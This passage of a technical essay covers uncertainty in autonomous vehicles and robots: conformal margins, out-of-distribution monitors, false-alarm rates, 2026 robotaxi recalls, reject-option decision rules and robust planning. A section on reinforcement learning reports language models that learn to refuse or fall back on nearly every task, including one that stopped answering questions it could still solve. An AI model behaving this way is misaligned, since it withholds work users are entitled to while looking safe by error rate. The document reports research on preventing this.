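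If the 99 held-out cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally probable, then the new error is no larger than the margin with a probability of at least 90%. Independent draws from the same source are exchangeable. The guarantee holds even if the network is poor or its errors don't follow a bell curve, though a poor network gets a wide margin. KnowNo, a method for deciding when a robot should ask a person for help, applies the same calculation to a list of possible actions.

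The 90% is an average over the sets of held-out cases that the engineers might have drawn. Once they have drawn one set, the margin's true coverage is fixed, and it may be higher or lower than 90%. With 99 independent cases, 95% of the possible sets give a true coverage between about 83% and 95%. With 999 cases, the range narrows to between 88% and 92%.

The guarantee also averages over easy and hard cases. Suppose 5% of pedestrians step out from behind a parked vehicle, and the 0.8 m circle contains their true position only 40% of the time. If it contains the true position of 92.6% of the others, overall coverage is still 90%, so the guarantee holds even though the circle misses six in ten of the pedestrians who are hardest to predict. Engineers can calculate a separate margin for this group, but they need enough recorded examples of it, and the vehicle must recognise when it is facing one.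 No margin can cover a person who may be hidden behind the van, because the vehicle has no prediction for that person.

A margin that covers each predicted position 90% of the time also doesn't cover the whole path 90% of the time. If the network predicts ten future positions, with a 90% circle around each, at least one circle could miss in 65% of cases if the errors were independent. Designers who need to cover the entire path can instead score each held-out path by its largest error and sort those scores.

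Exchangeability fails when conditions change after the engineers collect their data. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe a common form of this change, covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the correct answer for any given input stays the same. For example, developers may train a vision model on daytime images and then use it at night. A software module that treats temperatures as Celsius when the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit can have the same effect. In either case, the 99 old errors may be of little use for predicting the next one.

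### Adapting the margin to drifting data

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed adaptive conformal inference in 2021 for data that change over time. The controller keeps checking its earlier predictions and adjusts the miss rate that it uses to choose the margin:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t))

Here α is the target miss rate, 10% in the example, and α(t) is the working value at step t. The term err(t) is 1 if the true position fell outside the margin and 0 if it fell inside. The step size γ sets how fast the working value changes.

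With γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the working value α(t) by 0.009 and a hit raises it by 0.001, so nine hits offset one miss. After a single miss, α(t) drops from 0.100 to 0.091. The rank is then 100 × 0.909 = 90.9, rounded up to 91, so the next margin is the 91st smallest error. If more than one in ten predictions continue to miss, the margin keeps growing.

The long-run guarantee holds without any assumptions about the data. Whenever the working value α(t) falls to zero or below, the margin becomes infinite and cannot miss, which pushes α(t) back up. When α(t) reaches one, the margin is empty and always misses, which pushes it back down. α(t) therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates shows that the observed miss rate differs from the target by exactly the net change in α(t), divided by γ times the number of steps. If α(t) starts at 0.1 and γ is 0.01, the difference after T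 predictions is at most 91/T. With a 10% target, the miss rate must lie between about 1% and 19% after 1,000 predictions. After 10,000 predictions, which take almost 17 minutes at ten a second, it must be within one percentage point of the target.

None of this limits the misses in the next second. Suppose the delivery vehicle turns into a street covered in ice, where pedestrians slip and every prediction misses. The controller can check a one-second forecast only after that second has passed, so the vehicle travels its first 8 m with the old margin. After ten recorded misses, the working value is 0.01 and the margin equals the largest of the 99 old errors. The eleventh miss makes the margin infinite. By then another second has passed and the vehicle has travelled 16 m in total, more than the 12 m it needs to stop. A larger γ would shorten the delay but also make the margin fluctuate after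 every chance miss.

A controller could satisfy the guarantee with useless margins. For example, if it used an infinite margin nine times out of ten and an empty margin the tenth time, its miss rate would be exactly 10%. The method also learns only from people whose true positions the vehicle eventually observes, so it records no error for someone who stays hidden. An adaptive filter that learns only from accepted readings is limited in a similar way.

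### What monitors score

The margin can adjust only after predictions have gone wrong, so vehicles also need a monitor that checks their inputs. The innovation test does this for a single sensor with a simple motion model, but a camera image contains millions of values, and no formula predicts what the next image should look like.

A learned detector can fail inside its operating domain, so checking that the vehicle is within that domain is not enough. Hodge and colleagues illustrate this with a traffic-sign detector for European roads. A Chinese sign lies outside the detector's operating domain. A rare European sign lies inside it, but the detector may have had too few training images to learn it. The detector may also fail on other European signs because its developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. A check of the map or the weather would not reveal the last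 two problems.

A distance-based monitor measures how far an input's feature vector, the list of numbers that represents it inside the network, lies from those of the training examples. It may use the distance to the nearest few examples or to the centre of the whole set, scaled by how widely the examples scatter. This takes little compute, but distance becomes less informative as the number of dimensions grows, because most points are at similar distances from one another.

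Developers can also look for unfamiliar inputs with an ensemble, a set of networks trained on the same task from different random starting points. Training pushes the networks toward the same answers only on inputs like the training data, so a wide spread of answers suggests an unfamiliar input. The networks may still agree on a wrong answer, since they share training data and often a design.

Reconstruction error is the pixel difference between an image and the copy a network makes by compressing it into a short code and then rebuilding it. The network learns to copy images like those it trained on, so a large error is a sign that an image may be unfamiliar. But the error doesn't measure danger. A network that has never seen heavy smoke can still rebuild it accurately because it looks like a plain grey surface, while an unusual but harmless mural may produce a large error.

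Some scenes combine familiar objects in unfamiliar ways. A lorry carrying traffic lights contains only objects that a detector has seen before, but a vehicle should not obey those lights. AESOP, presented in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha et al., 2024), uses language models to catch such cases. It works in two stages because large language models are too slow to examine every frame.

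In the fast stage, a language model converts an observation of the scene into a vector, and the monitor compares it with stored vectors from ordinary operation. If the new vector is too far from all of them, a slower and more capable model assesses the anomaly and decides whether the robot should continue or switch to one of its fallback plans. The planner keeps those plans feasible while the slow model runs. In the paper's experiments, the fast comparison detected anomalies better than prompting a GPT model to reason about each scene in words, even when a fairly small language model produced the vectors. But when the language model receives the scene as a list of detected objects, that list omits anything the detector missed.

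### Setting the threshold

Each of these methods produces a score, and engineers must choose the threshold at which the vehicle reacts. They can set it using ordinary inputs, so that only a chosen fraction trigger a false alarm, or using dangerous inputs, so that only a chosen fraction go undetected. Once they fix one error rate, the other depends on how well the score separates ordinary inputs from dangerous ones.

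*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) simulated a local electricity network with 907 connection points, where a learned controller ran generators, batteries and transformers. An ensemble of neural networks predicted how well each action would turn out, and the spread of their predictions was the uncertainty score. Zhang used dangerous cases to set a threshold for this score. Whenever the score reached the threshold, a slower conventional controller took over and calculated an action that kept voltage and current within the network's limits.

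Zhang set the threshold at a low quantile of the uncertainty scores from held-out states in which the learned controller did much worse than a reference controller. With 99 such states and a tolerated miss rate of 10%, the conformal version of this calculation would set the threshold at the 10th smallest score. A new state of this kind would then fall below the threshold at most 10% of the time, provided it resembled the other 99.

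In the simulations, a tolerated miss rate of 10% led to a fallback in 75.8% of test episodes and eliminated 94.0% of the excess cost from violated network limits in critical states. Raising the tolerated rate to 20% reduced fallbacks to 61.5% of episodes and still eliminated 88.0% of that cost. The fallback rates depend on how many abnormal episodes the test contained, so they don't predict how often the conventional controller would take over on a normal day. The critical states came from artificial disturbances to load, price and solar output, and the 10% miss rate applies to disturbances of that kind. A different fault could be just as harmful but produce a lower score.

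The same study compared the ensemble's score with four monitors that measured how far an input lay from the training data or how rare it was among them. All five detected unfamiliar episodes about equally well, scoring a randomly chosen unfamiliar episode higher than a familiar one about 97% to 99% of the time. But only the ensemble's score tended to rise with the controller's loss of performance. Their rank correlation was 0.61, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with between −0.16 and −0.22 for the other monitors. In this network, distance from the training data was a good sign of novelty but didn't show whether the novelty mattered. A vehicle with a distance-based monitor might slow down for an unusual mural but not for a slightly unusual shadow that hides a hole.

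### False alarms and persistence

A monitor that checks the scene many times a second can raise an intolerable number of false alarms, even if the rate per check is very low. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. At one false alarm per 10,000 checks, it raises 3.6 false alarms an hour, and a fleet of 4,000 vehicles raises 14,400. If a vehicle meets a truly dangerous unfamiliar scene once in 100 hours, and the monitor always catches it, there will be 360 false alarms for every real one. People who respond to the alarms will soon expect them to be false.

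In Zhang's test, a threshold that caught 95% of unfamiliar episodes also flagged about 6% of familiar ones. Each episode was a simulated day, so a network operator would get a false alarm about once every 17 days. A vehicle that checked about ten times a second, with the same false alarm rate per check, would get over 2,000 an hour.

Even measuring a rate of one in 10,000 is hard. The conformal rule needs at least 9,999 ordinary inputs to set a threshold that strict. A vehicle records that many in 17 minutes, but they amount to far fewer than 9,999 independent examples because they cover only one kind of weather and a few streets.

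Designers often reduce false alarms with a persistence rule, which ignores an alarm until several checks in a row agree. The reasoning is the same as for consecutive rejections at a Kalman filter's gate. If the checks were independent, three false alarms in a row would occur only once in about 28 million hours of driving. But successive frames are a tenth of a second apart and show almost the same scene, so low sun that confuses the monitor in one frame will usually confuse it in the next.

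Suppose a false alarm has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame. The overall rate is still 3.6 false frames an hour, but they come in runs averaging ten frames, so a run starts about once every 2.8 hours. Since 81% of runs last at least three frames, the persistence rule lets through one false alarm about every 3.4 hours. The rule eliminates about a fifth of the runs, whereas the calculation for independent frames implied that it would eliminate practically all false alarms.

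Requiring an alarm to persist also delays the response. Waiting for the third frame adds 0.2 seconds, during which the delivery vehicle travels 1.6 m. Waiting for the tenth takes 0.9 seconds and adds 7.2 m to the 12 m stopping distance. A child who is visible for only a quarter of a second before stepping out would never satisfy the ten-frame rule. The vehicle can reduce the added distance by slowing slightly at the first alarm and stopping fully only if the alarm persists.

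Missed detections are just as correlated. If a monitor has a 50% chance of detecting smoke in a frame, its chance of missing the smoke in ten independent frames is only about one in a thousand. But a monitor that fails on a particular kind of smoke will probably fail on all ten frames, because they show the same smoke.

### Missed hazards in 2026

Zoox recalled its robotaxi fleet in July 2026 because the software in 105 vehicles "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke", particularly at active emergency scenes, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that on 20 June an empty Zoox vehicle had come upon smoke that hid a fire scene. Engadget's *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxi may be confused by smoke* cites the company's recall report, which says that no cones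 closed off the traffic lane. The vehicle drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and then stopped. Its late reaction suggests that it recognised some obstacle inside the scene but had not treated the smoke as a reason to stay out.

Fires are common enough on city streets that designers should expect them. A week before the recall, according to Reuters, the head of US road-safety regulation warned of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other emergency crews.

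By contrast, Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because of how they responded to flooded roads after detecting the water. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on 20 April an empty vehicle reached a flooded section of a 40 mph road, detected water that might be impassable, and drove on at reduced speed. A more sensitive monitor would not have prevented this, because the vehicle's decision rule called for slowing down when it should have stopped.

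On the same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict when and where its vehicles could drive on faster roads with an elevated risk of flooding. This approach relies less on the vehicle's sensors. It acts like a monitor with a very low threshold, since it also keeps vehicles off roads that turn out to be dry. The restriction did not end the problem. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its robotaxis were entering flooded streets.

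The recall over construction zones involved both kinds of failure. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), its vehicles failed to recognise signs closing freeway ramps in Phoenix, Arizona, and drove past them into planned construction zones, in one event on 11 April and five on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo said the software had given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, had not recognised the construction zone, or both.

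A vehicle approaching a line of cones records many frames of it, and the seven vehicles together must have recorded hundreds. If each frame had been an independent chance to detect the closure, seven failures in one day would have been almost impossible. But the vehicles ran the same software, so they shared its weaknesses. Adding vehicles to a fleet exposes such a fault sooner, but it doesn't give any single vehicle an independent check on its predictions.

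The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo started installing new software on 16 June and began resuming freeway driving on 25 June. The update was meant to recognise construction zones better and give them more weight relative to other hazards. It also made vehicles slow down when they detected a possible construction zone, so that even an uncertain detection leads to some response. Waymo also arranged for its remote staff to help more if a vehicle entered one.

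The changes did not prevent further incidents. Three Waymo vehicles entered a closed construction area on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, and on 6 November another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) and CBS News. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless vehicles, banned Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways on 11 November. The department found that the operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026) and noted that the Burlingame incident had happened despite earlier restrictions and corrections.

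Waymo replied that there had been no injuries or collisions. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that Waymo also suspended driverless freeway trips in its other US markets. Testing the new software on the April and May closures could not show how it would handle a different layout of cones or a line of patrol cars, just as a margin calculated from 99 old errors cannot cover a new kind of case. Before lifting the ban, the DMV wants evidence that the vehicles can detect construction zones and emergency vehicles and respond to them correctly.

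## Deciding whether to act, look or fall back

A controller has to turn its probabilities into an action, and it can choose the wrong action even when its predictions are right. The Waymo vehicle, for example, detected a flooded road but only slowed down. At the crossing, the delivery vehicle can drive on, move forward slowly to see past the van, or stop. It estimates a 2% chance that a person is in the hidden space.

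### Expected cost and the reject option

The usual rule is to choose the action with the lowest expected loss, which is the sum of each possible outcome's loss multiplied by its probability. If p is the probability that a person is behind the van, driving on has an expected loss of 1,000p, and stopping always has a loss of 5. The two are equal at p = 0.5%, so a vehicle that couldn't look should drive on only if it were at least 99.5% sure that the space was empty. At p = 2%, driving on has an expected loss of 20, so that vehicle should stop.

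Chow derived a rule of this kind for pattern recognition in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). His classifier has a reject option, meaning it can abstain from answering for a fixed penalty. According to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, the best policy is to abstain whenever the expected penalty for answering exceeds the penalty for abstaining. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.1 for abstaining, the classifier should answer only when it is at least 90% sure.

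*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) states Chow's threshold for a test that gives one point for a right answer, deducts λ points for a wrong one and gives nothing for abstaining. Answering scores better on average than abstaining if the chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ). The same formula applies to the crossing, where driving on is 5 units better than stopping if the space is empty and 995 units worse if it is not. So λ is 995/5 = 199, and the threshold is 199/200, or 99.5%.

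### The value of a look

Suppose the slow look misses a person who is there 5% of the time and raises a false alarm over an empty space 5% of the time. The vehicle stops if the look indicates a person and drives on if it doesn't. The expected cost has three parts:

- The look itself costs 1.
- If a person is there, the vehicle stops 95% of the time and hits them 5% of the time, which costs 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 54.75.
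- If the space is empty, the vehicle stops needlessly 5% of the time, which costs 0.05 × 5 = 0.25.

The total is 1 + 54.75p + 0.25(1 − p), or 1.25 + 54.5p. At p = 2%, this is 2.34, compared with 5 for stopping and 20 for driving on, so looking is the best of the three options.

The value of information is the expected loss of the best action without the information, minus the expected loss with it. *The Value of Information in War* credits Ronald Howard of Stanford University with inventing this measure in 1966. Without a look, the vehicle's best action has an expected loss of 5. Looking first reduces this to 1.34, before counting the loss of 1 from the look itself, so the look is worth 3.66. With a perfect sensor, the vehicle would stop only for the 2% of vans that hide a person. This would reduce the expected loss to 0.1, so no look at this crossing can be worth more than 4.9.

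Looking has value here only because it can change what the vehicle does. If the look finds no one, the probability of a person falls from 2% to 0.11%, which is below the 0.5% threshold, so the vehicle drives on. If it raises an alarm, the probability rises to 28% and the vehicle stops.

### Three zones

The best action depends on p, as the expected costs show:

| Probability of a person | Drive on | Slow look | Stop |
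|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.00 | 1.30 | 5 |
| 2% | 20.00 | 2.34 | 5 |
| 10% | 100.00 | 6.70 | 5 |

Driving on and looking have the same expected loss when 1,000p = 1.25 + 54.5p, which gives p = 0.13%. Looking and stopping have the same expected loss when 1.25 + 54.5p = 5, which gives p = 6.9%. Below 0.13%, the vehicle should drive on, because a person is so unlikely that looking would add more expected loss than it prevents. Between 0.13% and 6.9%, it should look. Above 6.9%, it should stop, because the danger of missing a person outweighs the chance of avoiding a stop.

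Medicine has used the same calculation for decades. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two limits on the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower limit, treat without further tests above the upper limit, and test and act on the result between the two. The limits depend on the test's reliability and risks and on the treatment's benefits and risks.

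The limits for the vehicle assume a single look, and planning over several looks takes a longer calculation. Asking a remote operator also counts as a look, and its drawbacks include the wait for an answer.

Minimising expected loss means accepting some collisions. If vehicles took a slow look at 10,000 crossings like this one, vans would hide a person at about 200 of them, and the look would miss ten of those people, leading to ten collisions. Stopping every time would prevent these collisions but raise the total loss from 23,400 units to 50,000. Anyone who finds ten collisions unacceptable is disputing the 1,000 units assigned to each. If each collision counted for more than 3,660 units, stopping would have a lower total loss than looking.

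### Overconfidence in the look

Now suppose the look actually misses 25% of hidden people, perhaps because children are harder to see past the van than the adults in the test data. The controller still uses a 5% miss rate, calculates a cost of 2.34, and looks. The true expected cost is 1.25 + 253.5 × 0.02 = 6.32, which is more than the cost of stopping.

If the controller had the right miss rate, it would calculate that even after a look that showed nobody, the chance of a person being there was 0.53%, just above the threshold for driving on. It would stop whatever the look showed, so it should stop at once without looking. Information never makes a controller do worse on average if the controller weighs it correctly, but it can if the controller overrates its sensor. In this example, the overconfident controller would drive on too often, so its expected loss would be 0.32 higher than if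 it stopped at once, even if looking itself added no loss.

The break-even miss rate is about 18%, so a small calibration error would do little harm at this crossing. Errors matter most when they move a probability across a threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is also vulnerable to them, because it no longer gives the best balance between misclassifications and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class, which gave better results on satellite and airborne images. Separate thresholds can offset an error that is consistent within a class, but engineers need labelled examples to find it, just as they would to recalibrate the probabilities.

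### Sensing a missing fact or assuming it

Early research on robot planning addressed a similar choice, which Krebsbach, Olawsky and Gini called the "defer/default question" in *Sensing and Deferral in Planning*. A planner can defer part of its plan until a sensor supplies a missing fact, or it can assume a default value and carry on. The default here is an assumption about the missing fact, not an action.

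They tested the choice on a simulated robot that had to close three tool boxes and bolt them shut. Each bolt needed a wrench of the right size, and the wrenches could be in any of the boxes. When the planner lacked a bolt's size, the robot could measure it or the planner could assume it. A run failed if the robot had to undo an earlier action, usually because it had bolted a box shut with a wrench inside that it needed later.

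When one bolt's size was unknown, the robot succeeded in every run if it dealt with that bolt first, but in only 63% of runs if it left the bolt until later. Even with the best order and strategy, success fell to 67% with two unknown sizes and 37% with three. Although the sensor never made a mistake, the robot failed because it had to start acting before it could measure everything, and some early actions spoiled the rest of the plan. Krebsbach and colleagues concluded that a robot should usually do most of its sensing early.

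An assumption doesn't have to be very reliable to be useful, because it lets the system plan further ahead. With three unknown sizes, assuming one of them was better than measuring all three if the assumption was right at least 55% of the time. The success rate was 67% with a correct assumption and about 37% with all three sizes measured, and 0.55 × 67% is about 37%.

At the crossing, the assumption that the space is empty is right 98% of the time, but acting on it has an expected cost of 20, compared with 2.34 for looking first. The tool box test counted every failure equally, but here a collision costs 200 times as much as a stop. Krebsbach and colleagues also wrote formulas for the expected cost when a robot can recover from a wrong assumption by using its sensor, and from a wrong reading by calling a person. These formulas suit mistakes that the robot discovers in time and can undo. They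 quickly become impractical because the time to evaluate one strategy grows as n × 3ⁿ for n unknown facts, which is 81 for three facts and about 590,000 for ten.

A more recent robot combines default assumptions with default actions. Vilchis-Medina, Godary-Déjean and Lesire (2021), in *Autonomous Decision-Making with Incomplete Information and Safety Rules based on Non-Monotonic Reasoning*, describe a controller for an underwater robot that films fish along straight lines. The controller assumes that the robot's position estimate is good enough unless the robot has never received a satellite or acoustic fix. Before each step, it checks the next planned action against its safety rules. If there isn't enough energy for that action, the robot returns to the boat. If a safety sensor fails, the robot shuts down by default, but designers can make it surface instead when certain sensors fail.

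These rules need no probabilities, so designers can write and check them easily. But they leave out how uncertain the robot is. Under the two position rules alone, a robot that received one fix and then drifted for an hour would still count as having a good position.

### When the probability is in doubt

The controller's 2% estimate may be unreliable, because it could be an average over all parked vans or come from a network operating in unfamiliar conditions. The controller could instead ignore the probability and compare the costs of its actions in each possible state. An action's regret in a given state is its cost minus the cost of the best action for that state.

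| Action | Cost if a person is there | Cost if the space is empty | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 1,000 | 0 | 995 |
| Slow look | 55.75 | 1.25 | 50.75 |
| Stop | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The worst-case rule chooses the action with the smallest maximum loss, so the vehicle stops. Minimax regret chooses the action with the smallest maximum regret, which is also stopping here. If a person is there, stopping is best and has no regret. If the space is empty, driving on would have caused no loss, so stopping has a regret of 5. Looking has a regret of 55.75 − 5 = 50.75 when a person is there, because it sometimes misses them.

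Designers usually know something about p, however. Suppose they are confident that it lies between 0% and 10%. At 10%, the loss is 6.70 for looking and 5 for stopping, so stopping is still better under the worst-case rule. Looking is better under minimax regret, because its largest regret is 1.70, compared with 5 for stopping. If p can't exceed 4%, the loss from looking is at most 3.43, and looking is better under both rules.

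#### The case for each rule

Choosing the action with the lowest expected cost gives the lowest average cost over many decisions. This suits a fleet that passes thousands of parked vans a day, because its average cost per van will be close to the expected cost. The result depends on the probabilities being right, as the earlier example of the overrated look showed.

A worst-case rule keeps its guarantee whatever the probabilities are, as long as designers have included every state that can occur. Musliner and Krebsbach (1996), in *Planning for Murphy's Law*, argue that probabilities are irrelevant when a failure is catastrophic and therefore unacceptable. Their planner checks every possible outcome of each action, assuming that its own actions take as long as possible and that dangerous outside events happen as soon as possible. It accepts only plans that avoid catastrophe under these conditions.

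The usual objection to worst-case rules is that they are too cautious. A delivery vehicle that ignored p would stop for every parked van, even on an empty road at midnight. In some scenes, no action is safe in every conceivable state. Musliner and Krebsbach acknowledge that extreme pessimism makes planning ahead impossible. They also report that researchers at the University of Michigan were adding probabilities to the system to judge which actions were most useful when resources were limited.

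Minimax regret penalises needless caution as well as danger, but its choice between two options can depend on whether a third is available, even if the vehicle would never take the third. Suppose p lies between 0% and 15%. The largest regret is 4.43 for looking and 5 for stopping, so the vehicle should look. If a roadblock rules out driving on without looking, the lowest-cost action at p = 0% becomes looking, at a cost of 1.25. The largest regret from stopping then falls to 3.75, so the vehicle should stop.

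For a vehicle, the range of p matters at least as much as the choice of rule. A range wide enough to cover anything makes the vehicle stop constantly, and one that leaves out the true value gives no protection. Setting the range well requires the same evidence as calibrating a single probability.

### Robust Markov decision processes

A vehicle makes many decisions in a row, and each one affects the next. A Markov decision process is the standard model for this. It lists the possible states, the actions, the reward for each step and the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and solving the process means finding the policy with the highest total expected reward. Later rewards usually count for less.

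Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describes a version for probabilities that designers don't fully trust. They replace each uncertain probability with a set of plausible values and look for the policy that performs best under the worst of them. This amounts to a game against an opponent who chooses the probabilities. If the opponent can choose separately for each action in each state, the lowest guaranteed cost from state s satisfies

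V(s) = minₐ maxₚ Σ P(s′) [c(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The controller chooses the action a, and the opponent then chooses P, the probabilities of the next state s′, from the plausible set. Here c is the cost of the step, and γ is a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later costs. A computer can start with a guess for V and apply the formula repeatedly until the values settle.

The calculation is efficient because the opponent's choice in one state doesn't restrict its choices in others, an assumption called rectangularity. But this assumption can make the policy too cautious. Suppose the vehicle will pass two crossings, and the chance of a hidden person is 8% at the one near a school and 1% at the other, but the map doesn't show which is which. A rectangular model allows 8% at both, so the vehicle stops twice, for a total expected loss of 10. Looking twice would reduce the loss to about 7.4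 whichever crossing is near the school, so the robust policy is worse in both possible cases.

Grand-Clément also covers models that link the uncertain probabilities, such as "Lightning does not strike twice". They can avoid this error but are generally harder to solve.

Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, address a milder form of excessive caution. Several policies can tie in the worst case but perform differently in ordinary conditions. For example, two routes might be equally slow in the worst storm while one is faster on a dry day. Their method chooses among the tied policies by how well they perform under less adverse probabilities, and it takes little more computing than the standard calculation. Because it only breaks ties, the vehicle still stops if stopping is even slightly better in the worst case.

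A system can also prepare several policies and choose among them once it knows more about the conditions. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) measures the regret of such a group by its best policy under each possible set of probabilities, and *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) also combines small sets of policies with minimax regret. If p lies between 0% and 15%, the best single action has a largest regret of 4.43. A vehicle that could choose correctly between looking and stopping would have a largest regret of 1.25, but it would first need to find out whether p was above or below 6.9%, perhaps from the time of day and a map of schools.

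### Learning when to fall back

Designers can also let a system learn when to fall back. In reinforcement learning, a system attempts many tasks, receives a reward for each result, and becomes more likely to repeat behaviour that earned high rewards. If only success earns a reward, a wild guess is always at least as good as falling back. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore gave a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error, and an intermediate value c for a fallback. To maximise its average reward, a system should then attempt a task only if its chance of success is above c, which is Chow's rule again.

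*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) applies a similar reward to language models that reason step by step. A model can abstain after any step, which ends its answer and earns a fixed reward. The best policy is to continue only while the expected reward from continuing is higher than that fixed reward.

#### Collapse into always falling back

Arora and colleagues first tested the reward in a simulated maze. The agent could succeed by reaching a goal or fall back by taking a clear passage to a safe square. Hitting a wall or running out of time counted as an error. The researchers trained the agent with GRPO and RLOO, two common policy-gradient methods. In both, the agent makes several attempts at each task, and training shifts probability toward the attempts that earned more reward.

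With c = 0.4, the agent learned within a few training steps to go to the safe square every time, under both methods. It initially reached the goal in about 20% of attempts, so an attempt earned about 0.2 on average, while the safe square earned 0.4. Falling back was the right choice at that level of skill, but it ended the practice that could have improved the skill. With RLOO, every tested safe-square reward of 0.3 or more led to the same collapse. With a reward of 0.1, the agent instead stopped falling back altogether.

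The collapse is hard to reverse because each update shrinks as the probability of doing anything else falls. If the agent falls back 99.9% of the time, successful attempts are too rare to have much effect. Rewarding the agent for acting more randomly didn't help, and most of those runs also ended in constant fallback. Arora and colleagues also tried tying the fallback reward to the current success rate. In mathematics training, this eventually eliminated fallbacks. One model fell back on about 30% of problems before the rate suddenly dropped below 0.5%.

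Che and colleagues independently found and analysed the same collapse in language models. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which should prevent such extreme changes. Che and colleagues prove that, in the models they analyse, the penalty's effect on training shrinks along with the reward's, because both are multiplied by a(1 − a), where a is the probability of answering. This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time.

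A model that is learning to stop answering questions can appear to improve during training. If answering everything loses points on average, the model's score rises towards zero as it answers less. In one test, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped answering questions within ten training steps, although it could still solve them.

#### Two remedies

Arora and colleagues' remedy, GracefulRL, replaces the average reward with a different training target:

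(1 − c) log(probability of success) + c log(1 − probability of error)

The logarithm makes each additional success count for more when successes are rare. Raising the success rate from 0.1% to 0.2% improves the first term as much as raising it from 10% to 20%. An agent that has almost stopped succeeding therefore still has a strong incentive to try.

To test the method, a language model played 500 new puzzles of Minesweeper, in which a player uncovers squares while avoiding hidden mines. It had 12 turns for each puzzle. Finishing the puzzle counted as a success, hitting a mine as an error, and running out of turns without hitting one as a fallback.

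| Training method | Fallback reward | Success | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxRL, with no fallback reward | 0 | 67.4% | 17.0% |
| GracefulRL | 0.25 | 66.0% | 13.4% |
| GracefulRL | 0.5 | 77.4% | 6.0% |
| GracefulRL | 0.75 | 73.6% | 5.6% |
| RLOO | 0.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The RLOO model never hit a mine because it had stopped attempting to finish, so it would have looked like the safest system if judged by error rate alone. GracefulRL with a reward of 0.5 improved both success and safety. Arora and colleagues hypothesize that the fallback reward steered the model toward safer positions from which it could finish more easily.

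They also trained a 4-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems at five levels of caution, set by an instruction in the prompt. On AIME, an American mathematics competition, the most cautious setting cut the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered the success rate by only 3.1 percentage points, which implies that the model declined at least 73% of the problems. Declining that often is sensible if a wrong answer is much worse than no answer, but a robotaxi that did so would be stopped much of the time.

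GracefulRL can also collapse into constant fallback. In the maze, with a fallback reward of 0.8, this happened when it made 16 or 32 attempts per update, and only 64 attempts preserved some success. The logarithm can amplify a success only if it occurs in the sample. If an agent succeeds 2% of the time, 16 attempts contain no success in 72% of cases, compared with 27% for 64 attempts.

The behaviour that maximises the new target also differs from the behaviour that maximises the original reward. Suppose attempts at a task succeed 10% of the time, practice can't improve this, and c is 0.4. Average reward is highest if the system always falls back, but the exact GracefulRL target is highest if the system attempts the task two-thirds of the time. Those attempts are useful for learning, but a vehicle on the road should not make them. In practice, the system makes a limited number of attempts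 during training, and when none succeeds, the update favours falling back.

Che and colleagues propose separating the prediction from the decision. The model always answers and states its confidence, and training rewards it for correct answers and accurate confidence. A threshold determines which answers to withhold, but only after training. Because the model can't abstain during training, it keeps practising how to answer. In their experiments, this increased correct answers and the share of questions answered, while also improving calibration.

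Arora and colleagues got a less favourable result when they compared a method of this kind with GracefulRL, which achieved more successes at a given error rate with both mathematics models they tested. The confidence method kept improving calibration after accuracy had started to fall, and one model used only the confidence values 0, 0.1 and 0.2. A confidence score for a single answer also doesn't extend easily to Minesweeper, where every move changes what the player can find out next.

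All these tests used language models or a small simulated maze, so they give little evidence about which method would work better in a vehicle. A separate confidence estimate does have a practical advantage there, because engineers can check it against held-out cases. If they raise the penalty for a collision from 1,000 units to 4,000, they can also change the threshold without retraining the model.

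## Choosing the default action

Stopping at the crossing gives the delivery vehicle a loss of 5 units whether or not a person is behind the van. Stopping is therefore easy to defend as the default action, as long as the brakes work, the traffic behind can get past, and somebody eventually deals with whatever stopped the vehicle. Any of these conditions can fail on a real road.

Five properties make a default action robust. Its result is acceptable under every hypothesis consistent with the data. It needs little information and doesn't rely on the component that has just failed. The system can keep it up until help comes, and it stays harmless when many units do it at once. Designers can rarely achieve all five fully. For example, pulling over leaves a car in a better place than stopping in its lane, but requires more information.

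### Common defaults and their assumptions

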